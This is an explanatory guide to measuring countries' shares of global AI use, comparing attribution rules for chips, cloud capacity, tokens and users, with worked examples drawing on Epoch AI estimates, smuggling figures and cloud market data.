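# How to measure national shares of global AI use in chips, clouds and models

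## Decide what is being counted and which country gets the credit

A country's share of global AI use is the part of the world's AI activity that an analyst credits to that country. The activity can be chips running in data centres, spending on cloud services, text that AI models process, or people who use a chatbot. No statistical office measures all of it. Even for hardware, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that governments treat computing capacity as a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is. Published shares are therefore estimates from partial records, and two careful estimates can differ widely just because one team counted chips and the other counted users.

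The US government wants these numbers because its stated policy, in the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to get American AI adopted worldwide and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. Other governments want the numbers so they can see how much they depend on foreign companies.

### The layers and the basic terms

An AI service depends on several layers of products, often sold by companies from different countries. The bottom layer is AI chips, processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out. Customers can use them over the internet from anywhere, without physical access (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The next layer is models, the trained systems that produce text, code or images. The top layer is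 applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which are the products people use directly.

The division into four layers is a convention. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) use eight in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, adding raw materials, energy, telecoms networks and connected devices. They think the shorter list overstates the United States' position. On their index, which converts market shares into a score from 0 to 4, China scores 3.0 for critical raw materials and 2.6 for devices, while the United States scores 0.1 for each. The United States leads in cloud (3.1 to 0.9) and applications (2.9 to 0.8), and China is slightly ahead in models (2.7 to 2.5). The wider list makes sense for industrial strategy but is less useful for measuring AI use. Most magnets and smartphones would exist without AI, so a country's share of those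 markets is not its share of AI use.

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through chips and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training is done once, while inference uses more computation with every request. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts inference at over 60% of computation at the major providers in early 2025. It credits the figure to the research group Epoch AI, but the reference it gives is dated 2023, so the figure deserves some caution. The same chips can do both jobs, so a chip count includes chips used to train models that nobody may ever use.

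Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Providers bill by the token, usually with one price for input and another for output.

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed-weight model is available only through its developer or hosts the developer has licensed. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, so inference providers (companies that run models, often other developers' models, and sell access to them) can serve DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek knowing who the customers are.

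### How many people use AI, and whose AI they use

People often run two questions together. One is how many of a country's people use AI. The other is whose AI the world uses.

The choice of what to count can change which country leads. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 15.4% of China's working-age population used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. But China has more than four times as many people of working age, so the same figures imply that it has well over twice as many users. CSIS also cites a July 2024 survey of organisations in which China led by percentage too, with 83% of Chinese organisations saying they were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones.

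A country's adoption rate measures how many of its people use AI, regardless of which country supplies it. If an office worker in São Paulo switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, Brazil's adoption rate doesn't change, but one user moves from an American model to a Chinese one. A politician therefore can't use an adoption rate to answer "are we losing the world market?"

### What fixes a share

A share is a fraction:

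share of country C = amount credited to C ÷ total amount counted

A national share is easy to calculate, but deciding what to count in the numerator and denominator is hard. In practice, the denominator includes only the use that the data source can record. The source's coverage is the fraction of all relevant use that it can record. For example, a 60% share of traffic on a platform that handles 2% of the world's traffic is 1.2% of the world's traffic.

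Changing the unit of measurement can more than double a country's share. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies ran 18% of the projects, but 48% when projects were weighted by investment. The same weighting lowered Chinese companies' share from 8% to 5%. These figures are imprecise because the team could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and the paper says it probably undercounts Chinese operators. But the gap between 18% and 48% is too large to be explained by missing data, and reflects the larger average size of US-run projects.

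Chips raise the same problem, because a new one can do the work of many old ones. Analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

The choice between tokens and dollars affects national shares even more. Goujon and colleagues report that companies have cut inference costs by as much as 90% by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models and keeping expensive American ones for hard tasks. If a market consists of one Chinese and one American model that each process a million tokens, the first for 10 cents and the second for a dollar, China has half the market in tokens and 9% of it in dollars. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to know whose model people are building on should probably look at the token share, and an investor at the dollar share.

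The attribution rule decides which country gets the credit. For computing power, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels: the territory where the data centre is, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company whose chips are inside. The paper applies these levels to nine big cloud providers. Of the 225 cloud regions it counted (a region is a group of data centres that a cloud company sells as one location), 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions that were on their own soil and owned by a domestic company. Brazil, the only host in South America, gets credit by territory but none by ownership. This is partly a result of which providers were studied, since three were American, three Chinese and three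 European, and no Brazilian-owned cloud could have appeared.

Even "the chip's country" is ambiguous, because it can mean where a chip is designed or where it is made. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*), but most of those chips are made in Taiwan. On the Rhodium index, the United States scores only 0.7 for semiconductors, below its score for models or cloud, while US partners score 2.5, because the index averages manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication and leaves out design.

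A company's nationality can also be ambiguous. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* describes how a Chinese firm on a US blacklist can register a subsidiary in Singapore that is, on paper, a Singaporean business. Analysts will credit the subsidiary's purchases to Singapore if they go by registration, but to China if they go by the parent's headquarters. Some rules also credit the same item to more than one country. Epoch AI, for instance, assigns a notable model to every country where an author of the paper introducing it has an institution, so national shares on its list can add up to more than 100%.

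National shares also depend on whether we measure a stock, such as the installed base of all chips delivered and still in use, or a flow, such as this year's sales. If a country has 900 American-designed chips and buys 100 more, all Chinese, then Chinese companies have 100% of the year's sales and 10% of the installed base. Something like this is happening in China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have not let domestic AI companies buy the advanced US chips that Washington had approved for sale, and concludes that American firms will no longer dominate the Chinese chip market. That conclusion is about sales, and the installed base still includes chips bought in earlier years.

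The same Brookings commentary says that US companies still hold an advantage in the global chip market, which raises the last choice, whether to include China's home market in the denominator. Goujon and colleagues find that use of Chinese AI apps remains largely in China and a few emerging markets. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the world uses 100 units of AI, with 30 in China, 30 in the United States and 40 elsewhere. Chinese models supply all 30 units in China, 3 in the United States and 8 elsewhere.

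| Denominator | Chinese models' share |
|---|---|
| Whole world | 41 of 100, or 41% |
| World without China | 11 of 70, or 16% |
| World without China or the United States | 8 of 40, or 20% |

People arguing that China dominates will use the first row, and those arguing that the United States does will use the second. The third row is the fairest measure of competition for customers in other countries because it excludes both home markets, but this also leaves out more than half of all use. None of the three is correct in general, but an analyst can't take one country's share from the first row and the other's from the second.

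### One request from Brazil

Suppose a firm in Brazil sends a million tokens to a DeepSeek model. It buys the service from an American inference provider rather than from DeepSeek, and the provider runs the model on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia.

| What the analyst counts | Who or what decides the country | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Company that designed them | United States |
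| AI chips | Place of manufacture | Taiwan, most likely |
| Computing capacity | Location of the data centre | Malaysia |
| Computing capacity | Owner of the data centre | United States |
| Dollars spent on inference | Company that sells the service | United States |
| Dollars spent on inference | Location of the customer | Brazil |
| Tokens | Developer of the model | China |
| Tokens | Company that runs the model | United States |
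| Users | Location of the user | Brazil |
| Model downloads | Developer of the model | China |

A single request can be credited to any of five places. The request also affects the count in each row differently. The chip count is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The download was counted when the provider fetched the weights, perhaps months earlier, and that count does not rise however many tokens follow. The tokens may go unrecorded unless the firm sent them through a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models through one interface and publishes its totals.

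The example is invented, but every part of it is common. Feldgoise and colleagues found that American-owned data centres full of American chips rent capacity to inference providers, including the US companies Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which use it to serve Chinese models to customers around the world. At least 16 providers with headquarters outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon's Bedrock service. The American chips are going into data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and, as in the example, Southeast Asia. They write that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad, so the common assumption that Chinese models run on Chinese chips is mostly wrong outside China. They see a contradiction in US policy, because American success in chips and clouds helps rival models spread.

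This evidence establishes that the supply exists, but it reveals little about volume, because 16 companies can list a model that few customers choose. It is still enough to refute any argument that the AI is American simply because the chips are.

Buying the service takes very little effort. The sample code on Baseten's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page uses OpenAI's software library, with the web address changed to Baseten's. So a developer can use a Chinese model on American servers through American software written for a competing model.

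The amounts in the dollar rows are small and vary by provider. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 14 providers of the version that DeepSeek released in September 2026. A million tokens in a typical mix of input and output costs from about 7 cents at DeepInfra to 37 cents at Baseten's fast service. So the Brazilian firm's contribution to a market measured in dollars can vary fivefold for the same model and number of tokens.

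Feldgoise and colleagues say that this kind of deployment earns direct revenue for Chinese developers. Goujon and colleagues are more doubtful, saying that models under permissive licences bring their makers little direct revenue and that some Chinese developers have started to require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Their doubts look right for this model, because LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run it commercially without paying a fee. Unless the provider has a separate deal with DeepSeek, none of the 7 to 37 cents goes to China, even though the developer's token row credits China with all the tokens.

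Real cases are also harder to fill in than the invented one. Microsoft's model catalogue offers an earlier DeepSeek model that Fireworks runs. Under the terms on Microsoft's *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page, customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's promises about where data stays do not apply. The customer buys through one American company and another runs the model, but the terms do not establish which country the processing happens in. If both companies report the sale as revenue, an analyst who adds up their accounts counts it twice. The chip rows are also hard to fill in. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it examined, and describes inference as equally opaque.

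### Which rule fits which worry

The choice of rule should depend on the concern behind the question. If the concern is legal control over the machines, location and ownership both matter. Richardson and colleagues explain that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so Malaysia and the United States could both assert authority over the data centre in the example. Whether either claim gives real control depends on enforcement and whether the company cooperates.

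In November 2026 the US Commerce Department used that kind of leverage when it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign or US clouds. Such rentals had long been legal, so a count by location would credit Malaysia, for example, with computing power that a firm in Hangzhou was using. The rule does not affect the Brazilian firm's request, because neither the customer nor the provider is Chinese.

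If the worry is that a foreign supplier could cut off access, the developer's nationality matters a great deal for closed-weight models but much less for open-weight ones. Goujon and colleagues note that Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 became unavailable to all users days after its launch in June 2026. When DeepSeek replaced the September version of V4.1 Flash on its own services on 17 October, other companies kept running the old weights on their servers. A high share of tokens from Chinese models on such servers is good evidence that people like those models, but weak evidence that anyone in China could switch them off.

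## Count the AI chips in each country

AI chips are easier to count than tokens or users because few companies design them, and the largest, Nvidia, reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Epoch AI, the research group behind the model list described earlier, publishes estimates of how many chips companies have sold, who owns them, who uses them and which countries import them. Its data put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% to 15%, depending on the method.

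### From revenue to chips

Vendors rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. For each quarter it takes what Nvidia earned from AI computing hardware, splits that between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, its new generation of chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200, the main Blackwell chip on sale at the time, at $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing the revenue by the price gives 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

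Price is the least certain part of this estimate. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and press and analyst figures for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. But Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Its combined total is within 3%, which is good for an estimate made from outside the company.

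The evidence is weaker for other companies' chips. Google designs TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by the production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon's chips, which relies mainly on one disclosure and on analysts. For Huawei, it combines shipment figures from outside analysts. A US–China comparison therefore has weaker evidence for China than for the US.

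### From chips to H100-equivalents

The next step is to convert the count into H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. These are calculations on short, low-precision numbers, and developers now use them widely to run models. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

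The same kind of conversion applies to the Blackwell example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, uses conversions that work out to about 2.5 H100e per B200, so the 260,000 to 330,000 chips sold in that quarter equal roughly 650,000 to 825,000 H100e.

This step matters especially for China, because US export rules led Nvidia to design weaker chips for Chinese customers. One was the H20, which Nvidia sold from early 2024 until Washington restricted it in April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to only about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. Using China's share of Nvidia's revenue as its share of computing power therefore overstates China's computing power, in this case more than threefold.

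### Lags, old chips and error bars

The total includes all the chips that vendors have delivered, many of which aren't running yet. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler still has to build and ship the server, and the data centre then takes weeks or months to install it.

These delays matter because the industry is growing so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about a quarter of all the computing power delivered so far was delivered in the last three months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer, lower figure of 2.5-fold a year for the computing power sold each quarter since 2024. At that rate, the recent portion would be a fifth. In either case, a three-month delay leaves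 a large part of the counted stock out of service and inflates the share of whichever country is buying fastest.

Retired chips are a smaller problem because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, although it thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. But if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 3% of it, so scrapping all of them wouldn't change the total much. Retirements will matter more if growth slows.

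Epoch AI gives most of its figures with a 90% confidence interval, a range that it thinks has a nine in ten chance of containing the true number. It gets the range by running its calculation repeatedly with different plausible prices and volumes. For most chip sales figures, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

Countries' shares are often more certain than the totals. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's sales by 20%, it has overestimated the chips of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta alike, so their shares relative to each other barely change. An error in Nvidia's total affects China's share more, because many of China's chips come from Huawei and the error therefore changes the world total much more than China's count.

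### Shares under each attribution rule

With a world total in hand, the analyst still has to assign the chips to countries.

| Attribution rule | United States | China | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Over 90% | 8% at most | New computing power in 2026, central estimates |
| Owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Stock at the end of 2025, smuggled chips excluded |
| Location | 72% | About 10% | Chips acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 |
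| Location, known clusters only | About 75% | 15% | Clusters recorded by May 2025 |
| User | About 28% for five labs | No estimate | December 2025 |

The United States is far ahead of China in all four rows that cover both countries. But the highest figure for China is three times the lowest, so quoting only one could easily mislead.

### By designer: Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips, but just under 4% by estimated computing power (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). Using the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei raises that share to only 6%. The newest Ascend has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

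The main bottleneck is memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower, more plentiful kind, and most of the rest will depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out this year. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

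The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That puts Huawei's output below 0.5% of Nvidia's, about an eighth of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI also finds a gap of nearly 200-fold for 2026, but only for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so the disagreement may be mostly about which chips to include. Chips with smuggled memory still work, so Epoch AI's higher figure is the right one for a share of this year's chips.

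China has other AI chip designers besides Huawei. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the market research firm IDC for chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. If every chip not made by Nvidia was Chinese and as fast as Huawei's average, Chinese designers would have supplied about 2.4 times Huawei's computing power, or roughly 7% of the 2026 total when that total includes Google's recent TPU shipments. The table rounds this upper bound up to 8%.

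IDC calculates shares by number of chips, so its figures can't show whether Nvidia or Huawei supplies more of China's computing power. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would amount to about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s, or 678,000 if they were all H200s, which have about the same peak speed as an H100. Huawei's 572,000 chips fall between these totals, at around 340,000 H100e based on the average computing power of its chips that year.

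Huawei's exports are harder to estimate than its production. Chinese customs statistics combine all kinds of chips. James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, reports that China exported $177 billion of chips in the first half of 2026, nearly double the year before, and that the average chip was worth about a dollar. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend chip. The growth in exports therefore came almost entirely from other products and isn't evidence that Chinese AI hardware is spreading.

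Feldgoise and colleagues write that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, which suggests that few are left to export. As a rough bound, if Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, that would be 88,000 H100e, or 0.4% of Nvidia's output that year. Such exports could matter a great deal to one small country, but they would not noticeably change national shares of the world's AI chips.

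### By owner, with the smuggled chips put back

Epoch AI identifies chip owners by combining vendors' disclosures with analysts' and press reports of large purchases. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud provider, not the company renting them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, and the 71% excludes smaller American owners such as CoreWeave.

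Chinese owners are fairly easy to identify as a group, often by chip model. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for Chinese buyers, and almost all of Huawei's Ascend chips stay with Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, published in April 2026, groups all of these under "China", with just over 5% of the world's total. Huawei had by then overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's nominal computing power.

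That 5% is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. Epoch AI's sales data include Huawei and Cambricon but not T-Head, Kunlunxin or Hygon, which together accounted for 14% of the chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Smuggling is probably the larger omission.

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers get around this by first selling the chips to a company in another country. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI made the estimate twice, working from opposite ends of the trade.

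The first version starts with the approximately 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

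The scaling factor is close to a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of the trade, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, and allows a range of 10% to 80%. This version gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The second version multiplies the number of dealers in China that reporters found by the number of chips each one sells. The ranges here are even wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips a year for one dealer. The median is 700,000. The two versions roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same dealers and shipments appear in both. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e, falls inside Epoch AI's range.

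To include smuggled chips in China's share, the analyst has to move them from another country's count to China's and leave the world total unchanged. Epoch AI derives that total mostly from vendors' sales, so it already includes these chips because Nvidia had sold them to somebody.

The world total also has to be from the same date as the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. It also says that the roughly 300,000 H100e in reported cases equals about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. From these:

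| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | China's share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | About 5.5% |
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | About 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | About 8.5% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | About 13% |

The shares are approximate because the inputs are rounded. A stock of 19 million or 26 million would also fit the "about 3%" figure, and would put the last row at 15% or 11%, respectively. Smuggling could more than double China's share, and in the last row most of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips. Even then, American owners keep a very large lead.

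The national count and the world total should be from the same date. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger than the world's whole stock at the end of 2025, so dividing the 660,000 by the stock at the end of 2026 would give a share of under 1.5% instead of the correct 3%.

### By location, from customs records

Epoch AI's newest data set counts chips by the country where they ended up, regardless of who owns them. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into a finished unit, so Epoch AI can use trade records to trace them from there. It then adds the chips that China makes itself. In October 2026, it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

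The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Chips are hard to count from customs records because they often cross borders inside other products. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, around 15% of the world's chip production. But US customs recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world's chip imports. Most of the rest arrived inside servers, phones and other devices. An analyst who looks up only "chips" in the trade statistics will therefore miss most of the chips entering the United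 States, and has to track servers as well.

Importing and exporting countries can also record different amounts for the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap if smugglers hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials and then declare it normally in China, where reselling the chips is legal. But the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs offices can classify the same goods differently, and goods that go through Hong Kong may appear under another destination.

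At the ratio of dollars to H100e in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion buys about 180,000 H100e. That is below the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range, but Malaysia is only one route. It would be wrong to add the 180,000 to the 660,000, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and both figures may well include the same chips.

Export and import records both miss some shipments. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If they had got through, no count of server exports would have included them. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In November 2026 the US government added licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,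 according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The new licence requirements should improve the records of legal trade, but they probably won't add smuggled chips to those records.

China's share of AI chips is 10% by location and 5% by owner. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, since counting the median estimate of smuggled chips as Chinese-owned raises the owner figure to 8.5%. But the two data sets cover different periods and may not count the same Chinese chips, so the adjusted figure may be close to 10% partly by chance.

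### The older count of known clusters

Before the customs data, people usually took shares by location from a database of known AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work as one machine. As of May 2025, the database put the United States' share of the world's cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, Epoch AI reported. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the database, estimates that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but people still quote the shares, often without mentioning this.

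The paper still describes the split between countries as broadly representative. That may be right, but low coverage can badly distort a country's share if it is uneven across countries. Suppose that China really has 5.5% of the world's computing power, and that the database includes 30% of China's clusters and 10% of everyone else's. China's recorded share would then be 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 9.45), or 15%, and the database would cover 11% of the world's computing power. The 30% and 10% are invented, but they show that a true share of 5.5% could produce the published figure.

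The error could equally go the other way. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public. This is a good reason to suspect that the figure for China's total computing power is too low, but its share isn't necessarily too low, because American companies don't announce every cluster either.

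For single sites, satellite images can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it wasn't fully running. By May, cars were parked outside and the fans left coloured streaks in the images, as spinning fans do. Epoch AI estimates the chips inside from the cooling equipment, company statements and a reported figure for how full the racks are. Its estimate for August 2026 is 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts.

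That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have close to 1.2 million H100e in late 2026, about as much computing power as China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. A country can spread its chips over many smaller sites, so the 7% isn't a national share.

### By user

Most leading AI developers rent their chips, so the company using a chip is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five American-owned labs were using in December 2025, based mostly on their disclosures about electrical power, along with financial filings and analysts' reports.

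| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 28% of a world stock of 22 million. American use is at least this high, because the total leaves out every other American company. The data set has no Chinese labs, so it can't provide a Chinese total for comparison. Adding them would require data on the chips they rent as well as those they own, because some Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries.

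The five labs behind most of the famous American models were using only 28% of the world's AI chips, while five American cloud and internet companies owned 71%.

### Why a share of chips is not a share of use

Some of the difference comes from chips doing work that most people wouldn't call using AI. Google and Meta run large models to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI considers these systems highly lucrative and thinks they need a lot of computing power, but it can't tell whether they use more or less of the companies' chips than cloud customers and in-house labs do. Someone scrolling through Instagram is using those chips, but probably wouldn't tell a survey that they had used AI that day.

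Training and research take another large part. OpenAI used more than half of its computing power to develop models in 2024, and in 2025 it divided that power about evenly between developing models and serving them to customers. Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore have very different amounts of AI use if one was training new models and the other was running finished ones.

Other chips sit unused. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. They amount to about 600,000 H100e, half as much computing power as China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025. Nvidia may already have booked the revenue, and a customs analyst who counts Hong Kong as part of China may already have credited the chips to China, even though none of them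 had processed a request.

Even when chips are running, their actual speed depends heavily on software, but H100e measures only theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. So China's share of useful computing power is probably lower than its share of H100e.

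Memory has the opposite effect. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters again and again, so the speed of its memory often matters more than its peak number of operations. Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in operations but 1.4% in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. One H100e of chips sold this year therefore produces more AI output than one H100e sold last year, and a country with newer chips will have a larger share of the world's AI output than of its H100e.

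Finally, a chip's users can live in any country. OpenAI has around one billion users, roughly three times the population of the United States, so at least two-thirds of them must live elsewhere. Many of the chips in the 72% serve these users.

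## Divide the cloud market by revenue and location

Cloud revenue comes only from computing that outside customers pay for. It therefore excludes chips sitting in warehouses and chips that companies use internally, such as those Meta uses to choose Instagram posts, both of which a chip count can include. However, cloud revenue can also come from computing unrelated to AI, such as running a payroll database.

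### How researchers turn accounts into shares

The most widely quoted cloud shares come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that is now part of TechInsights. Synergy waits until most of the big cloud companies have published their quarterly results. Then, as Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) explains, it estimates what they earned from renting out computing power, from platforms for building software, and from private clouds hosted for single customers. It tracks more than 120 providers, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*. The share is a simple division:

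provider's share = provider's cloud infrastructure revenue ÷ all providers' cloud infrastructure revenue

Synergy estimated the whole cloud market at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists Synergy's market shares alongside each company's reported revenue, and comparing the two shows roughly how Synergy adjusted the reported figures.

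| Company | Reported cloud revenue | Reported revenue ÷ $168 billion | Synergy's share | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46 billion | 27% | 26% | 29% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Google | $30.7 billion | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| Oracle | $11.6 billion | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Alibaba | $7.1 billion | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Synergy gives Google a smaller share than its reported revenue implies, and Oracle a much smaller one. This is probably because Synergy counts finished software, such as email and accounting programs, as a separate market, while both companies include a lot of it in their cloud revenue.

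Classifying cloud revenue as infrastructure or software takes judgement, and that judgement can change. In 2024 Synergy moved some of Azure's revenue into the software market, which by itself lowered Microsoft's share of the infrastructure market. In the same quarter Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 64% of the market as Synergy defines it, but 68% when private clouds are excluded.

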